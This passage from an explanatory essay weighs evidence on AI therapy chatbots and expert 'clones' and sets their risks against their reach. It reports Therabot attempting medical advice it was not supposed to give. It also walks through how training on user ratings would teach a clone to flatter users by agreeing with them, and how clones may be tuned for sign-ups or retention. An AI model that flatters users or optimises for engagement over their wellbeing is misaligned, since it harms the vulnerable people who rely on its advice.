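Participants also reported trusting Therabot about as much as people trust a therapist. MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) said the research suggested that AI could work as well as human clinicians or better. The trial can't show this, because it didn't compare Therabot with therapists. The claim depends on comparing Therabot's results with results from other trials, whose participants may have been more or less ill. People often sign up for a trial when they feel worst, so some of the 51% improvement would probably have happened anyway. The comparison group accounts for this, so the trial is good evidence that Therabot was better than waiting.

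People also supervised Therabot. *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a company's blog post, reports that staff stepped in 15 times because a user expressed suicidal thoughts and 13 times because Therabot had tried to give medical advice it wasn't supposed to give. At that rate of 28 interventions a month for 106 people, a clone with 39,000 users would need more than 10,000 a month. In the comparison by Scholich and colleagues, only three of the seven chatbots gave the suicidal client a specific number to call, and just one of them did so right away.

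By 2026, researchers were comparing therapy chatbots with stronger alternatives than a waiting list. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026), Kuta and colleagues randomly assigned people to a therapy chatbot or a general one, the comparison most relevant to someone buying a clone. The therapy group did slightly better on depression and anxiety, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial was also too small to show that the two were equally good.

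Two other studies found that specialized design did help. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial by the company Limbic, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one text session of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT). In this rare direct comparison with professionals, Limbic's system, a language model with an added "cognitive layer", delivered CBT better than licensed therapists or plain language models did. But delivering CBT well in one session doesn't necessarily make people better, and the therapists couldn't see their clients over text.

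The other, a coaching experiment summarized in Reichman University's *Psycho-Tech*, compared human coaches, ordinary GPT-4, and an AI coach called Hey Sherry that followed prepared scripts and questions. Hey Sherry produced the largest improvement in emotional well-being. Stanford researchers describe a larger experiment with a similar result. Four chatbots each led people through one exercise drawn from earlier research, such as savoring a good experience or thanking a friend. Among 2,922 participants, all four improved well-being more than a control chatbot did.

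These successful systems added a method to the base model, not a famous person's voice. A clone could do the same if its source has a good method and the developer builds it into the conversation, but another chatbot could probably use that method too, under a different name. A persona could add something of its own by making people more likely to follow the method, but the trials don't show whether hearing it from Robbins or Perel would have that effect.

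The people who make these systems also run many of the tests. Limbic designed the trial of its own product, and *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a trial conducted across several institutions, has two authors who work for the company Flourish Science. Independent trials would be more convincing, though the developers' involvement doesn't make these results wrong.

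### Why clones are hard to improve

AlphaGo improved because each game ended with a score, and Physical Intelligence's robots improved because someone could see whether a shirt was folded. The results of advice may take a year to appear, and the person who received it may never report them. One user quoted by Regan says the Robbins twin helped them end a business relationship "with clarity and confidence", but we can't tell from the review whether ending it was a good decision.

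What a company does get quickly is ratings. Suppose people ask a clone whether they should quit their jobs, and the developer tries two kinds of reply on 100 people each, with these invented results:

| | Liked the reply | Better off a year later |
|---|---|---|
| "You're right to quit" | 90 | 50 |
| "What would you do the month after?" | 70 | 60 |

A system trained on the ratings would learn to agree with people, even though the question helps more of them. The ratings are also much easier to collect. A standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

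n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. It gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For the ratings, n is about 60, and the developer could have the answer the same day. For the outcomes, n is about 385, and the developer would have to keep in touch with all 770 people for a year.

Ratings also leave out most of the people who gave up. Steno reports an average of 4.9 stars from more than 1,500 App Store reviews, but the twin has tens of thousands of users, and those who found it useless or upsetting may have cancelled without leaving a review. The Center for Humane Technology's *Esther Perel on Artificial Intimacy* (2023) summarizes a related point Perel made on a podcast that year. She said that many clients are pleased with therapy bots, but that they may have lowered their expectations to fit the technology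 and they receive less effective care.

Some companies also have goals for their clones besides helping users. Coachvox's *The types of professional that need an AI clone* tells coaches that a clone can build their waiting list, and describes another that adds people to a mailing list. Training a clone to get sign-ups would be easy, because they are quick to count. A company that sells a clone by monthly subscription also earns more if people keep using it, whether or not they still need it.

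Coaches themselves learn from much the same feedback. They hear mostly from clients who stayed, and rarely find out what would have happened if they had given different advice. A coach could therefore hold a mistaken belief for decades while hearing only thanks. This makes systematic errors more likely in coaching than in chess, where a player who is wrong keeps losing.

### The case for using a clone

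Most people who use a clone couldn't otherwise get an hour with its source. WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated* quotes the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, who sees the attraction as the "democratization of expertise". The United States has a serious shortage of mental health professionals, and a chatbot is available at three in the morning, when therapists usually aren't. People may also find it easier to tell a machine about something they're ashamed of.

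A clone that helps a smaller share of people than its source can still help more people in total. Suppose a coach sees 50 clients a year and improves the lives of 20. David AI, a Delphi clone of the spiritual teacher David Ghiyam, has 39,000 active users, according to Rude Vulture. A clone with that many users would help 390 people if it helped only one in 100. If it made one in 50 worse off, though, it would harm 780.

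Consistency can also give a clone an advantage over its source. Perel called herself "often forgetful", and her clone doesn't get tired or confuse one client with another. Goldberg's formulas had a similar advantage over his clinicians, but a chatbot that gives in when a user objects is less consistent than a formula.

Large numbers of users would also make clones easier to study than the experts they copy. A company with 39,000 willing users could run about 50 year-long comparisons like the one about quitting a job, using a different 770 people for each. No coach sees enough clients to do that. The comparisons would need consent, careful protection of private conversations and someone on call for emergencies. If they worked, the company could find out which of the expert's ideas help and remove the unhelpful advice from the clone, even if the expert still believes in it.

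Some of the best uses of a chatbot may be alongside a professional. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Heinz imagines a patient leaving a session with an exercise, such as gradually facing a fear, and a chatbot to guide them through it. The therapist would still see the patient afterwards and could notice if the exercise had made things worse.

An ordinary chatbot is an alternative to a clone and may cost less. In Webb (2026), *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances recalls spending many hours on an article about whether chatbots would replace therapists. He gave a chatbot the same assignment, and in seconds it produced a summary "almost as good as mine". Seligman himself uses general models heavily. FlexOS reports that he used Claude and ChatGPT for his book on agency to study how five ancient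 civilizations wrote about human choice, because he doesn't know the languages. A clone limited to his own writings could not have helped him study those texts.
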